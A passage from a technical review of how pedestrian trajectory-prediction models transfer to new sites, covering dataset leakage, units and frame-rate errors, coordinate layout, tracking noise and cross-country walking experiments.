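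The networks also had help. Xu and colleagues trained them on the source scene together with the target's validation data, which are separate tracks from the same place as the test tracks. (Their own network, built to adapt to the target, saw only the observed part of those tracks and averaged 0.96 m.) For five of the pairs they also trained the existing graph networks without any target data. This is how Social-STGCNN's ADE changed:

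| Pair | With target validation data (m) | Without (m) |
|---|---|---|
| ETH to Hotel | 1.83 | 2.18 |
| Hotel to Univ | 1.38 | 2.30 |
| Univ to Zara 1 | 0.82 | 1.59 |
| Zara 1 to Zara 2 | 0.47 | 1.23 |
| Zara 2 to ETH | 0.98 | 1.73 |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for installing a finished model at a new site. SGCN's results were similar, with its error for the Zara pair rising from 0.48 to 1.12 m.

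The error of 1.23 m looks more like the result of too little training data, or of poor training on it, than of a new way of walking. The two Zara recordings have similar surroundings, and Zhao and colleagues list an ADE of 0.30 m for the same network on Zara 2 when it trains on the other four scenes, also without target data. The rise should therefore not be attributed to the move from one Zara recording to the other. A network trained on Zara 2 itself would help to settle the question, but the 20-pair test has no such reference, so the size of the transfer gap is unknown for those pairs. Xu and colleagues did train three networks on data from the target scene, but only for ETH. These networks did considerably better than the leave-one-out results, so there does seem to be a real transfer gap for that scene.

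The error also changes when the training and test sets are swapped. A network trained on Hotel and tested on ETH had an error of 3.02 m, compared with 1.83 m for the reverse, a difference of 1.19 m. Part of this difference arises because ETH is harder to predict. Subtracting the constant-velocity error on each test set leaves 2.01 m and 1.51 m, which reduces the difference to 0.5 m. For Hotel and Univ, the same subtraction leaves 0.84 m when the network is trained on Hotel and tested on Univ, and 0.38 m for the reverse.

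A likely reason for the remaining asymmetry is that one scene can contain most of the situations found in another, but not vice versa. A network trained on both slow and fast walkers can handle a site where everyone is slow, but one trained only on slow walkers has no examples to draw on when someone hurries past. An evaluator should therefore test in the direction of the planned move, because a good result from a busy station to a quiet campus is little evidence that a model trained on the campus will work at the station.

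### From ETH and UCY to Stanford

Zhao and colleagues ran a more recent test across datasets that includes simple rules as well as networks. Their system, TrajEvo, uses a language model to write short Python programs that forecast paths. It scores each program on recorded tracks, uses the language model to combine or change the better ones, and repeats. The final program runs without the language model. The researchers developed the programs on ETH/UCY, then tested them on the Stanford Drone Dataset alongside three networks trained on ETH/UCY. One of these networks, EigenTrajectory, builds each path from a small set of common motion patterns.

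The table compares the leave-one-out results on ETH/UCY with those on Stanford, given as average ADE / FDE. Every method except plain constant velocity and social force could be scored on the best of 20 varied forecasts.

| Method | ETH/UCY (metres) | Stanford (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Social force | 1.06 / 1.90 | 33.64 / 60.63 |
| Constant velocity | 0.52 / 1.15 | 18.82 / 37.95 |
| Constant velocity, 20 varied forecasts | 0.47 / 1.02 | 16.28 / 31.84 |
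| Trajectron++ | 0.31 / 0.52 | 46.84 / 70.71 |
| EigenTrajectory | 0.21 / 0.34 | 14.55 / 25.71 |
| MoFlow | 0.20 / 0.32 | 17.14 / 28.56 |
| TrajEvo programs | 0.35 / 0.70 | 12.59 / 23.99 |

The ranking on ETH/UCY poorly predicted the ranking on Stanford. MoFlow had less than half the ADE of varied constant velocity on ETH/UCY but a slightly higher ADE on Stanford, although its final positions were still better. Trajectron++ clearly beat constant velocity on ETH/UCY but had about two and a half times its error on Stanford. The evolved programs were worse than all three networks on ETH/UCY but better than all of them on Stanford. The paper's claim that the evolved programs improve on both older rules and networks by over 20% is right for varied constant velocity, at 23%, but their ADE is only 13% below EigenTrajectory's.

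The programs may transfer well because their forecasts stay close to constant velocity. In the program evolved for Zara 1, 14 of the 20 forecasts continue the person's recent average velocity with small random changes, and three more turn the latest velocity by a random angle. The program gets most of its information from the track it has just observed, so it depends less on the place where it was developed.

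Units may explain some of the networks' error on Stanford. According to the code's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *TrajEvo* page, multiplying the Stanford error by 100 returns it to the original scale, so the programs received positions in hundreds of pixels. If a pixel covers 3 cm of ground, a normal step of 0.5 m becomes about 0.17 units, which a network trained in metres would process as if the person were barely moving. Constant velocity is unaffected because it repeats the latest displacement, whatever the units are. If the networks received the same coordinates, converting the tracks to metres would remove part of their error.

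The comparison also has no network trained on Stanford, so it ranks the models but doesn't measure the transfer gap. It tests transfer in only one direction. The preprint refers to a reverse experiment in its appendix, but the appendix doesn't contain one.

### How a test can mislead

A test that appears to use a new setting can include a location from the training data. When developers leave out Zara 2, the training data still contains Zara 1, which was recorded at the same location. The two Zara scenes have the lowest errors in Social-STGCNN's leave-one-out results. Developers can avoid this overlap by grouping recordings by location before dividing them, which leaves ETH/UCY with four groups instead of five. Similarly, a company with ten recordings from three stations has three places to test on, however many cameras it used.

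Tuning on the target is harder to spot. A developer might save ten versions of a network during training and report the one with the lowest error in the target setting. If all ten are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 cm, the chosen one will look about 5 cm better than it is. That is as large as many differences between published networks. Researchers can also tune to a target collectively without intending to. Finet and colleagues reviewed 155 papers from 2020 to 2024 that all tested on ETH/UCY. After so many attempts on the same five scenes, the designs researchers still use are partly those that happen to suit these scenes. An evaluator should keep back some target data until every choice about the model is final, and use it once.

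Best-of-20 scoring can also distort a comparison across settings when developers design for it. Zhao and colleagues prompted the language model for at least one good trajectory out of 20, and the system reported back which of the 20 positions had most often held the best one. The same score is used on Stanford, where a single forecast from one of these programs might be no better than constant velocity. *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Evaluation for Urban Autonomous Driving* recommends measures that assess the whole set of forecasts, such as negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what people did. At a minimum, a transfer test should also report the error of the forecast to which the model gives the highest probability.

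Finally, overlapping windows make results look more certain than they are. Let n be the number of windows, m the number per person, s the standard deviation of the errors and ρ the correlation between errors from the same person. The standard error of the average is then roughly:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Xu and colleagues count 24,334 tracks for Univ, but these are windows from only 434 people, about 56 each. Suppose s is 0.4 m and ρ is 0.8. Treating the windows as independent gives a standard error of 0.3 cm, while the formula gives 1.7 cm. With a standard error of 1.7 cm, a 2 cm lead over another network could easily be due to chance. An evaluator can get a realistic range by resampling whole people, or by resampling blocks of several minutes to account for the errors that people walking together share.

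The 20 pairs come from only five scenes, and resampling cannot make up for having so few examples from which to predict how a model will do at a new site. Each scene appears in eight pairs, so one odd recording can affect 40% of the results. The average of 1.22 m also gives the 181 test tracks from ETH the same weight as the 24,334 from Univ.

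## Separating changed behaviour from changed layout and recording

If a council remounts the camera over a square and the coordinate axes turn by 90 degrees, paths that used to run along the x-axis will run along the y-axis, even though people walk as they did before. A network trained on the old recordings may then forecast badly. A network trained on the new recordings would do well, so the old one would show a large transfer gap. The gap alone wouldn't show whether the recording or the way people walk had changed.

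### Layout that a network learns by accident

Schöller and colleagues found a real case of this in 2019 when they compared several networks with the constant-velocity baseline in leave-one-out tests on ETH/UCY. The average displacement errors (ADEs) below are in metres and are for models that make a single forecast. RED is a recurrent network, and SR-LSTM is an LSTM that also uses the neighbours' tracks. The SR-LSTM figures come from its developers.

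| Model | ETH | Hotel | Univ | Zara 1 | Zara 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| RED | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| SR-LSTM | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Linear regression | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.67 | 1.59 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Plain LSTM | 0.54 | 2.91 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.99 |

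The baseline has the lowest average error, but nearly all of its lead over RED comes from Hotel. On the other four scenes, their errors are within 2 cm of each other. The plain LSTM has the lowest error on ETH, but its error on Hotel is more than ten times the baseline's.

*Attention-aware Social Graph Transformer Networks for Stochastic Trajectory Prediction* (2023) also found that a simple linear model beat some deep networks on Hotel. It attributed this to the scene's straight paths and low density, which should make prediction easy, and to overfitting by the networks. Schöller and colleagues found that the networks had overfitted to the directions in which people walked in the training scenes. When they plotted the tracks, most Hotel paths ran vertically and most paths in the other scenes ran horizontally. A network that receives positions in the scene can learn that people at certain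 coordinates tend to move in a certain direction, even without a map, but at Hotel the same coordinates belong to a different street.

To test this explanation, they retrained the feed-forward network with relative coordinates, meaning each person's displacement from one step to the next. This stopped the network from linking places with movements, and its ADE on Hotel fell from 1.59 to 0.45 m. The network could still learn that people mostly walk horizontally, so they also turned each training path by a random angle. The ADE fell to 0.30 m, only 3 cm above the baseline's, so almost none of the original error was due to the way people at Hotel walk. RED's row in the same table repeats all three Hotel values, which may be a misprint.

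If everyone in the training street walks east or west, a network that learns this will make better forecasts there, so a test in the same street won't reveal that the network relies on the street's layout.

Some of the large errors in the 20-pair test were also on Hotel. The five existing networks that Xu and colleagues moved from ETH to Hotel had ADEs of 1.68 to 2.21 m, six to eight times the baseline's 0.27 m, though the protocols differ. Best-of-20 scoring and the added Hotel validation tracks helped Xu and colleagues' networks, but those networks were trained mainly on one scene instead of four, and Xu and colleagues count only 70 sequences in ETH. Schöller and colleagues also accepted test tracks with as few as two future positions, which lowers the average error because shorter forecasts are easier. But Zhao and colleagues also report a low baseline error on Hotel, 0.32 m. The people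 at Hotel are easy to forecast, so most of the networks' error probably comes from what they learned, or didn't learn, from ETH.

Learned locations can't fully explain the errors. Xu and colleagues' network uses positions measured from the centre of the group, and it still had an ADE of 2.12 m when trained without any Hotel data.

### When the clock is wrong

Part of the explanation may be that the ETH video runs too fast. In *SR-LSTM*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2019) treat six of its frames as 0.4 seconds, whereas earlier work used ten. With ten frames, people appear to walk 1.67 times as fast as they did, and a forecast labelled 4.8 seconds covers eight seconds of walking.

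Correcting the timing reduced the average ADE of their plain LSTM from 0.63 to 0.55 m. The error fell from 1.00 to 0.84 m on ETH, and from 0.58 to 0.43 m on Zara 1, whose timing they hadn't changed. ETH is one of the training scenes when Zara 1 is the test scene, so a timing error in one recording can worsen forecasts in another.

The timing may also explain why two papers report different errors for the baseline on ETH. Schöller and colleagues report an ADE of 0.58 m, while *How many Observations are Enough?* (Monti, Porrello and colleagues, 2022) reports 1.07 m. On the other four scenes, the two papers agree to within 9 cm. This explanation is uncertain because Monti and colleagues describe making the same correction.

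Xu and colleagues mention no correction. If their speed figures are in metres per step, people moved 0.437 m per step at ETH and 0.178 m at Hotel. A network that expected ETH's average speed at Hotel, but got the direction right, would overshoot by another 0.26 m at every step. Its average error over 12 steps would be:

$$0.26\times\frac{1+2+\dots+12}{12}=0.26\times 6.5\approx 1.7\ \text{m}$$

This is close to the errors they measured. Slowing ETH down by the factor of 1.67 would reduce the estimate to about 0.55 m. But the same calculation gives only 0.4 m for the move from ETH to Zara 1, where Social-STGCNN's error was 1.30 m, so speed can't explain all of the error.

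The problem extends beyond one old video because most networks receive a list of positions without the time between them. Someone walking at 1.25 m/s covers 0.5 m between positions at 2.5 frames per second, but only 0.125 m at 10 frames per second. A network trained at the lower rate will treat the same person recorded at the higher rate as barely moving.

In *OmniTraj*, Gao, Luan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by giving the network the frame rate as an input. A small additional network converts the rate into a list of numbers and adds it to the representation of each observed position. To separate timing from other differences between datasets, they used only tracks of professional basketball players. They trained on tracks at 5 and 2.5 frames per second and tested at one frame per second, with different numbers of observed and predicted positions. With the additional network, the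 best-of-20 ADE fell from 1.87 to 1.18 m, or 37%, and the FDE fell by 51%. When they instead added the frame rate as a separate item in the input sequence, the ADE fell only to 1.74 m.

The paper also reports reductions of over 70% on two datasets that the network was not trained on. On TrajNet++, a collection of real and synthetic pedestrian tracks, the ADE was 1.01 m, compared with 3.40 m for an older pre-trained network, Multi-Transmotion. On the Stanford data it was 0.93 m, compared with 3.58 m. But the two networks differed in more than frame rate. A version of OmniTraj pre-trained on tracks alone, without body poses and other visual information, had errors of 1.57 and 1.91 m, so a good part of the improvement came from the richer training data. The basketball test gives a better estimate of what frame-rate information contributes, although basketball players don't move like pedestrians.

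Gao and colleagues don't compare these results with constant velocity. Monti and colleagues measured an error of 0.69 m for constant velocity on Stanford, also over 12 steps at 2.5 frames per second. They prepared the tracks differently, but constant velocity, which needs no training, may well still be more accurate.

### Shorter observations

A model may also receive fewer positions than it expects. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van might have been visible for less than a second, while the model was trained on 3.2 seconds. In *Adapting to Length Shift*, Yi Xu and Yun Fu, who also worked on the 20-pair test, identify two reasons why shorter input is a problem for transformers. Transformers label each position with its place in the sequence, and these labels can change when the sequence is shorter. Transformers also rescale their internal values in a way that suits the sequence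 length they were trained on.

Their results for vehicles in nuScenes, a self-driving dataset, separate the effect of this mismatch from that of losing information. A transformer trained and tested with four observed positions had a best-of-five ADE of 1.86 m, which rose to 2.26 m when it was tested with only two. A copy trained and tested with two positions had an ADE of 2.02 m. Having less information therefore accounts for 0.16 m of the 0.40 m rise, and the mismatch accounts for the other 0.24 m.

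For pedestrians, the older positions seem to contain little information. When Schöller and colleagues cut the history from seven displacements to one and retrained the networks, average ADE fell slightly, from 0.42 to 0.41 m for the feed-forward network and from 0.41 to 0.40 m for RED. Monti and colleagues found that a transformer did worse with less history, with an ADE of 0.43 m for eight positions and 0.57 m for two. But when they trained the two-position network to imitate the eight-position one, its ADE was 0.46 m. The last two positions therefore contain most of the useful information, even if some networks need extra training to use it. If a model's error rises sharply on short tracks, the evaluator should suspect a mismatch between training and test tracks before concluding that these pedestrians are unpredictable.

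To prepare their network for short tracks, Gao and colleagues trained it with the last two positions always visible and most of the earlier ones hidden. When the network received just two positions on nuScenes, its ADE rose by 11%, compared with 57% for a network trained for the dataset's usual track length.

### Tracking noise and camera calibration

Benchmarks usually supply clean tracks, but a robot has to rely on an automatic tracker. Monti and colleagues measured the effect on the Stanford data by replacing the observed positions with the output of Deep SORT, a widely used tracker. The people, their true future paths and the network stayed the same, but ADE rose from 0.55 to 0.84 m. In one scene it rose by only 2 cm, but in another it more than doubled, from 0.64 to 1.38 m. These figures exclude people whom the tracker confused with someone else or lost within eight steps, so the effect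 in practice would probably be larger.

An evaluator who compared hand-labelled source tracks with automatic tracks from the target could easily mistake a rise of this size for a change in behaviour. Comparison with the baseline doesn't rule out this mistake, because noise affects the baseline too. Its ADE on the automatic tracks was also 0.84 m.

A smoother version of the baseline can help. Suppose each observed position has an independent error with standard deviation σ along each axis. If the baseline takes its velocity from the last two positions, the resulting error in the final forecast position has a standard deviation of

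$$\sigma\sqrt{13^2+12^2}\approx 17.7\,\sigma$$

If it uses the average velocity over all eight positions, this falls to

$$\sigma\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{19}{7}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{12}{7}\right)^2}\approx 3.2\,\sigma$$

With σ at 5 cm, these are 88 cm and 16 cm. The smoother baseline reacts late when someone turns, so it may do slightly worse on clean tracks. If it does much better in the target setting, the tracks there are probably noisy.

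Mistakes in calibration, which converts positions in the image to metres on the ground, distort measured speeds and paths. If the conversion stretches every distance by 20%, speeds and forecast errors both rise by 20%, for the baseline as well as the network. If it uses the wrong camera tilt, people walking steadily towards the camera can appear to speed up. An uncorrected wide-angle lens makes straight paths look curved near the edge of the image. The tilt and lens errors vary across the image, so an evaluator can look for them by plotting the baseline's error across the scene and by measuring something of known size, such as a paving slab, in several places.

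### Did the neighbours matter?

Schöller and colleagues also concluded that information about neighbours doesn't improve forecasts. They trained the feed-forward network and RED without data on neighbours, then with the last eight positions of the 12 nearest people. In another version, they supplied those people's true future positions, which no real system could have.

| Network | No neighbours | Neighbours' past | Neighbours' true future |
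|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, average ADE (m) | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| RED, average ADE (m) | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Their explanation is that interactions are either too complex to predict or too weak, on average, to affect the error much. Scenes as sparse as those in ETH/UCY should show a weak average effect. If one forecast in 20 involves someone stepping aside, and information about the neighbours reduces the error in those cases by 0.3 m, the overall ADE improves by only 1.5 cm.

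The networks' design may also have contributed. Adding the neighbours' past motion increased the feed-forward network's input from 14 numbers to 206, and the training data contained few close encounters from which it could learn how to use the extra numbers. In one example, the network predicted that a person would walk into a stationary group, although its input included the group's future positions.

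Zhang and colleagues had more success with a network that learns which neighbours to take into account. Their plain LSTM had an average ADE of 0.53 m without neighbours and 0.52 m when it gave equal weight to everyone in a 20 m by 20 m area. The error fell to 0.46 m when the network learned to select among them. Neighbours' motion therefore helped this network, but not enough to beat the 0.39 m that Schöller and colleagues measured for constant velocity. An evaluator can't infer much from either result about a packed station, where people constantly have to react to each other.

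### Checking the causes in order

The evaluator should rule out the simplest recording problems first, because an error in units or timing affects every later comparison.

1. Match the units and frame rate. Convert the target tracks to the units used in training, resample them to the same time step and supply the usual number of observed positions. Then check the walking speed. *EgoTraj* (2026), a dataset recorded from the walker's viewpoint, has an average of 1.25 m/s and gives 1.2 to 1.4 m/s as typical. An average of 3 m/s would point to a mistake, but a normal average doesn't rule one out. People strolling at 0.75 m/s would appear to walk at 1.25 m/s in a video as accelerated as ETH's. The evaluator should also time something in the video whose real duration is known, such as a traffic-light cycle.

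2. Use relative coordinates. The developer can use displacements or place the origin at each person's last observed position. Zhang and colleagues' plain LSTM did better with the moved origin, at 0.63 m against 0.76 m. A network trained on absolute positions will need retraining.

3. Rotate the tracks. Even without retraining the network, the evaluator can turn all the target tracks, and any map, by an angle θ, run the model and turn its forecasts back:

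$$E(\theta)=\text{average of }\lVert R_\theta^{-1}f(R_\theta x)-y\rVert$$

Here R_θ is the rotation and f is the model. A model without a preferred direction has the same error at every rotation angle. If the error is 0.3 m at some angles and 1.5 m at others, the network has learned the source's layout, and the developer should retrain it with random rotations.

4. Run the baseline on the same tracks, in both its two-point and smoother versions. If it does well where the network does badly, as at Hotel, the people are predictable and the problem lies with the network or its training data. If both do badly, the tracks may be noisy or the people may turn and stop a lot.

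5. Only then consider whether the remaining error comes from behaviour.

In their transfer tests, Monti and colleagues used 2.5 frames per second for every dataset and placed the origin at the last observed position. After these steps, a transferred model can still have a larger error than one trained on the target dataset. Their transformer trained on Stanford had an average displacement error of 0.55 m on ETH, compared with 0.54 m when they trained it on the other ETH/UCY scenes. On Lyft, a dataset recorded from self-driving cars, the Stanford-trained model's error was 0.41 m, compared with 0.24 m for the same design trained on Lyft and 0.29 m for constant velocity. But Lyft's tracks include cars as well as pedestrians, so the 0.17 m gap between the two transformers isn't evidence that people walk differently.

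A much larger study has the same difficulty. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) converted 24 pedestrian and vehicle datasets to ten frames per second and tested one network design on all 552 pairs of training and test sets. A second network summarised the motion in each dataset. The more two datasets' summaries differed, the larger the error tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. For differences in average speed alone, the correlation was 0.62. The datasets therefore still differed greatly after their frame rates were matched, but the summaries combine layout, behaviour and sensing, and some pairs consist of one dataset of pedestrians and one of motorway traffic.

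To check for a difference in behaviour, the evaluator can look in both recordings for pairs of pedestrians who approach each other head-on at similar speeds, with no obstacle within three metres, and record which way they step and how far. Rotating a path doesn't swap left and right, so the random rotations in step 3 don't affect this check. A developer who adds mirror images to the training data, however, removes any preference for one side. A coordinate system can also be mirrored by accident, because image coordinates usually increase downwards and ground coordinates usually increase upwards. People who pass on the right would then appear to pass on the left, so the evaluator should check a few encounters against the video before reporting a difference in which side people prefer.

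## Testing across countries and populations

Once an evaluator has corrected the units, timing and coordinates, any remaining error may be because people at the new site move differently. The best evidence on the size of such differences comes from experiments in which people in different countries did the same task on the same course. Most of these experiments measured the fundamental diagram, the relation between crowd density and walking speed or flow. Very few researchers have trained a model on data from one country and tested it on data from another.

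### The same course in Germany and India

Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty (2009), in *Comparison of Pedestrian Fundamental Diagram Across Cultures*, repeated a German experiment in Kanpur, India. In both countries people walked in single file round an oval course 17.3 m long. The straight sections were 0.8 m wide, too narrow for overtaking, and the researchers told everyone not to overtake or push. They tested groups of 15, 20, 25, 30 and 34 people, as well as one person alone, and timed each person over the same 2 m stretch. People walking in line can't choose which side to pass on, so the experiment mainly measures how closely they follow each other.

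People walking alone averaged 1.24 m/s in Germany and 1.27 m/s in India, which is not a significant difference. Within each country the measurements had a standard deviation of about 0.15 m/s, five times the difference between the averages.

The two groups did differ when other people were on the course. The distance from a walker to the person in front is the headway, h. Chattaraj and colleagues fitted a straight line relating it to speed, v:

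$$h=a+b\,v$$

Here a is the headway at which people come to a stop, and b is the extra room they keep for each additional metre per second of walking speed. In Germany a was 0.36 m and b was 1.04 s, compared with 0.22 m and 0.89 s in India. Both differences were statistically significant, and each line explained about 90% of the variation in its country's data. Doubling the length of the Indian course made no significant difference.

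The Indian walkers' speeds also varied more. With 15 people on the course, speeds ranged from 0.63 to 1.11 m/s in India and from 0.81 to 0.96 m/s in Germany. A model may therefore have larger errors for the Indian group even if it was trained on data from India.

The Indian and German groups differed in more than nationality. All the Indian walkers were men, while the German group included women. The Indian group consisted of graduate students, technical staff and local residents, and the German group of students and institute staff. The Indian course was outdoors, and people walked round it clockwise instead of anticlockwise. The significance tests treat the 139 Indian and 170 German measurements as independent, although in a single file everyone's speed depends on the person in front. Chattaraj and colleagues think culture is one cause of the difference, but they ask for experiments with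 more cultures and other mixes of people before anyone draws a strong conclusion.

### From headway to forecast error

Rearranging the line gives the speed for any headway, v = (h − a)/b. At a headway of 1 m, the German walkers would move at 0.62 m/s and the Indian walkers at 0.88 m/s. After 4.8 seconds, a German and an Indian walker who started side by side would be 1.25 m apart. If both were walking freely, they would be 0.14 m apart after the same time.

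A forecast would seldom be wrong by as much as 1.25 m, because a trajectory model sees how fast each person is already walking. If an Indian walker continues at 0.88 m/s with the headway unchanged, even the constant-velocity baseline is right. The error arises mainly when the spacing changes during the forecast. Suppose the headway shrinks from 1 m to 0.6 m. The German fit then implies a slowdown of 0.38 m/s and the Indian fit one of 0.45 m/s. If a model trained in Germany starts from the observed speed and subtracts the German slowdown, its error after a time t is at most:

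$$|\Delta h|\left(\frac{1}{b_{\text{India}}}-\frac{1}{b_{\text{Germany}}}\right)t = 0.4\times 0.162\times 4.8\approx 0.31\ \text{m}$$

The error could be larger if the model has learned a typical speed for each headway. At a headway of 0.6 m, it would predict 0.23 m/s, while the Indian walker moves at 0.43 m/s, so the predicted final position could be off by up to 0.94 m. Such a model might also forecast a slowdown when nothing changes, because few people in its training data walked at 0.88 m/s so close behind someone else. An evaluator can test for this by selecting people whose headway stayed nearly constant and checking whether the forecast positions consistently fall short of the actual ones.

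A planner who simulates a building before it opens has no observed speeds to start from, so the full difference between the German and Indian fits carries through to the results. At a headway of 1 m, the German fit predicts that about 37 people a minute would pass a given point in each line, compared with about 53 for the Indian fit.

### France, China and Ghana

Jelić, Appert-Rolland and colleagues (2011), in *Properties of pedestrians walking in line*, ran a similar experiment in France with up to 28 people in a ring-shaped corridor and recorded their positions with motion capture. They found that a single straight line relates speed to headway only at headways below about 1.1 m and speeds below about 0.8 m/s. Between 1.1 and 3 m people slow down only slightly, and above 3 m they walk at the speed they prefer.

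*Experimental examination of the alleged influence of cultural differences* (Bilintoh and Zhang, 2022) compared pedestrians in China and Ghana. In Ghana, students and teachers at a secondary school walked round a 25.7 m course in groups of 10 to 60. The table gives the published fits and the speeds calculated from them. The German row uses the refit by Jelić and colleagues, who left out speeds above 0.8 m/s.

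| Country | a (m) | b (s) | Speed at 1 m headway (m/s) | Speed at 0.6 m headway (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.37 | 1.01 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| India | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| France | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| China | 0.29 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Ghana, one fit | 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Ghana, another fit | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.26 |

The Indian group stands out at both headways, but part of the difference may come from how its line was fitted. Jelić and colleagues could not check whether the fit included speeds above 0.8 m/s. It probably did, since some Indian walkers reached 1.11 m/s. Headway rises steeply with speed in that range, so including it would make the line steeper and the estimate of a too low. Excluding those speeds hardly changed the German fit, but the German walkers were slower.

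Jelić and colleagues call the cultural differences weak and note that speed varies linearly with headway below one metre in all three countries they compared. That describes the shape of the relation fairly, but the size of the difference depends on the headway. The French and German fits differ by 0.11 m/s at a headway of 1 m, or about half a metre over 4.8 seconds. At 0.6 m, the difference over the same time is about 13 cm. The instructions also differed. The French volunteers were told to walk naturally, as if alone in the street. In *Comprehensive Review and New Analysis Software for Single-file Pedestrian Experiments*, Subaih, Tordeux and Chraibi (2024) list instructions, background music and social distancing among the influences that researchers have studied in such experiments. Any of these could be mistaken for an effect of culture if it differs between two countries.

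The comparison of China and Ghana adds little. Bilintoh and Zhang give more than one fit for the Ghanaian walkers without explaining why. At a headway of 1 m, the Ghanaian walkers would be 37 cm behind the Chinese walkers after 4.8 seconds under one fit and 1 cm behind under another. Bilintoh and Zhang also write that the Chinese group was less sensitive to density, but that its speed fell faster as density rose.

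### Age, sex and passing side

The all-male Indian group would be a serious problem if men follow each other more closely than a mixed group does. Bilintoh and Zhang's fits suggest that they do. At one person per metre, the fitted speed is 0.75 m/s for men walking together and 0.54 m/s for a mixed group, a difference almost as large as the one between India and Germany. But they also describe the change in mixed groups as insignificant.

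Better evidence suggests that sex matters little. In *Influence of Gender Composition in Pedestrian Single-File Experiments* (2023), headway had by far the largest effect on speed, followed by unexplained differences between individuals. Standard variable selection removed the walker's own sex, age, height and weight from the model, and the sex of the person in front accounted for less than 1% of the effect. In an earlier school experiment, *Influence of individual factors on fundamental diagrams of pedestrians* (2021), sex and height stayed in the model, but unexplained individual differences again mattered more. The all-male group in Kanpur therefore probably doesn't explain most of the difference between India and Germany, though the Kanpur data can't confirm this because no women took part.

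The evidence on age is less consistent. The school experiment found a stronger effect for age than for sex, but the earlier studies it reviewed contradict each other. *Contrastive study on the single-file pedestrian movement of the elderly* (2019) compared older people with another age group. In both groups, speed no longer depended on headway above 2.6 m, and the slopes relating speed to headway were similar. If older people differ mainly in preferred walking speed, a model can infer most of the difference from their recent positions. Those positions would not help it predict the motion of someone who stops to rest or needs longer to turn.

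A model can't detect which side people customarily pass on until they start to step aside. *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009) interprets the preference for one side as a learned convention. Two people avoid each other more easily if both favour the same side, so each person benefits from doing what most others do, and the preference becomes stronger where people meet often.

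In the multi-country recordings in *ACME*, pedestrians tended to pass each other on the same side as they drive, which is the right in Germany and the United States and the left in Japan and Singapore. The tendency was weaker at the Asian sites, especially in narrow corridors. Those sites were also more crowded, and many of the close encounters there were between people following each other, which provide no evidence about passing.

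Even a clear preference leaves many exceptions. In *Go left or right?* (2019), people standing round a circle walked to the opposite point, and 68.75% of them went round on the right. In *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019), people walked down a Japanese corridor with a box in the middle, and between 17 and 20 of 32 turned left, depending on the box. The paper tentatively links the leftward turns to left-hand traffic. But if people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would still occur about one time in five. People also have less reason to follow a convention when avoiding a box, because a box doesn't step aside.

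### Crossing the same virtual street in Germany and Japan

Crossing a road is a different decision from following someone in a crowd. A person who walks close behind others may still wait for a long gap in traffic, so results on headway shouldn't be used to predict when people will cross, or vice versa.

The most direct test of learned models in two countries is *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024), which used recordings of 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo. Each wore a virtual reality headset and physically walked across a simulated two-lane street 60 times. The cars drove at 30 km/h, 2.5 to 8.5 seconds apart. Some trials had a zebra crossing, and others had virtual pedestrians who crossed alongside the participant.

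Zhang and colleagues describe the Japanese participants as more cautious. Participants crossing alone accepted a median gap of 6.5 seconds in both countries, but the average was larger in Japan. For trials without a zebra crossing, the averages calculated from the paper's absolute and percentage errors are about 6.1 seconds in Japan and 5.9 in Germany. The Japanese participants also waited longer, a median of 12.7 seconds compared with 9.5 in Germany.

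The presence of other pedestrians affected the German participants more than country did. When the virtual pedestrians stepped into a risky four-second gap, the median gap the Germans accepted fell from 6.5 to 5.5 seconds. The Japanese median stayed at 6.5 seconds, although the lower quartile fell from 5.5 to 4.5. A recording of people crossing alone would therefore be a poor guide to a street where people usually cross in groups.

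The models predicted which gap people would accept, whether they would use the zebra crossing and what path they would take. To predict the path, the researchers tried one set of inputs available before the person entered the road and another that added the cars' positions and speeds at the moment of entry. Unlike the usual trajectory models, none of these models received the person's past positions. One of the methods tested was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

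| Prediction | Model | Germany, trained there | Germany, trained in Japan | Japan, trained there | Japan, trained in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted gap, mean error (s) | Linear | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| | Random forest | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| | Neural network | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Zebra use, accuracy | Logistic regression | 90.3% | 84.6% | 90.7% | 86.5% |
| | Support vector machine | 91.7% | 87.2% | 92.5% | 87.3% |
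| | Random forest | 91.9% | 90.9% | 91.6% | 82.7% |
| | Neural network | 94.3% | 91.2% | 94.3% | 90.9% |
| Path before entry, ADE (m) | Linear | 0.94 | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.51 |
| | Random forest | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| | Neural network | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Path at entry, ADE (m) | Linear | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| | Random forest | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| | Neural network | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

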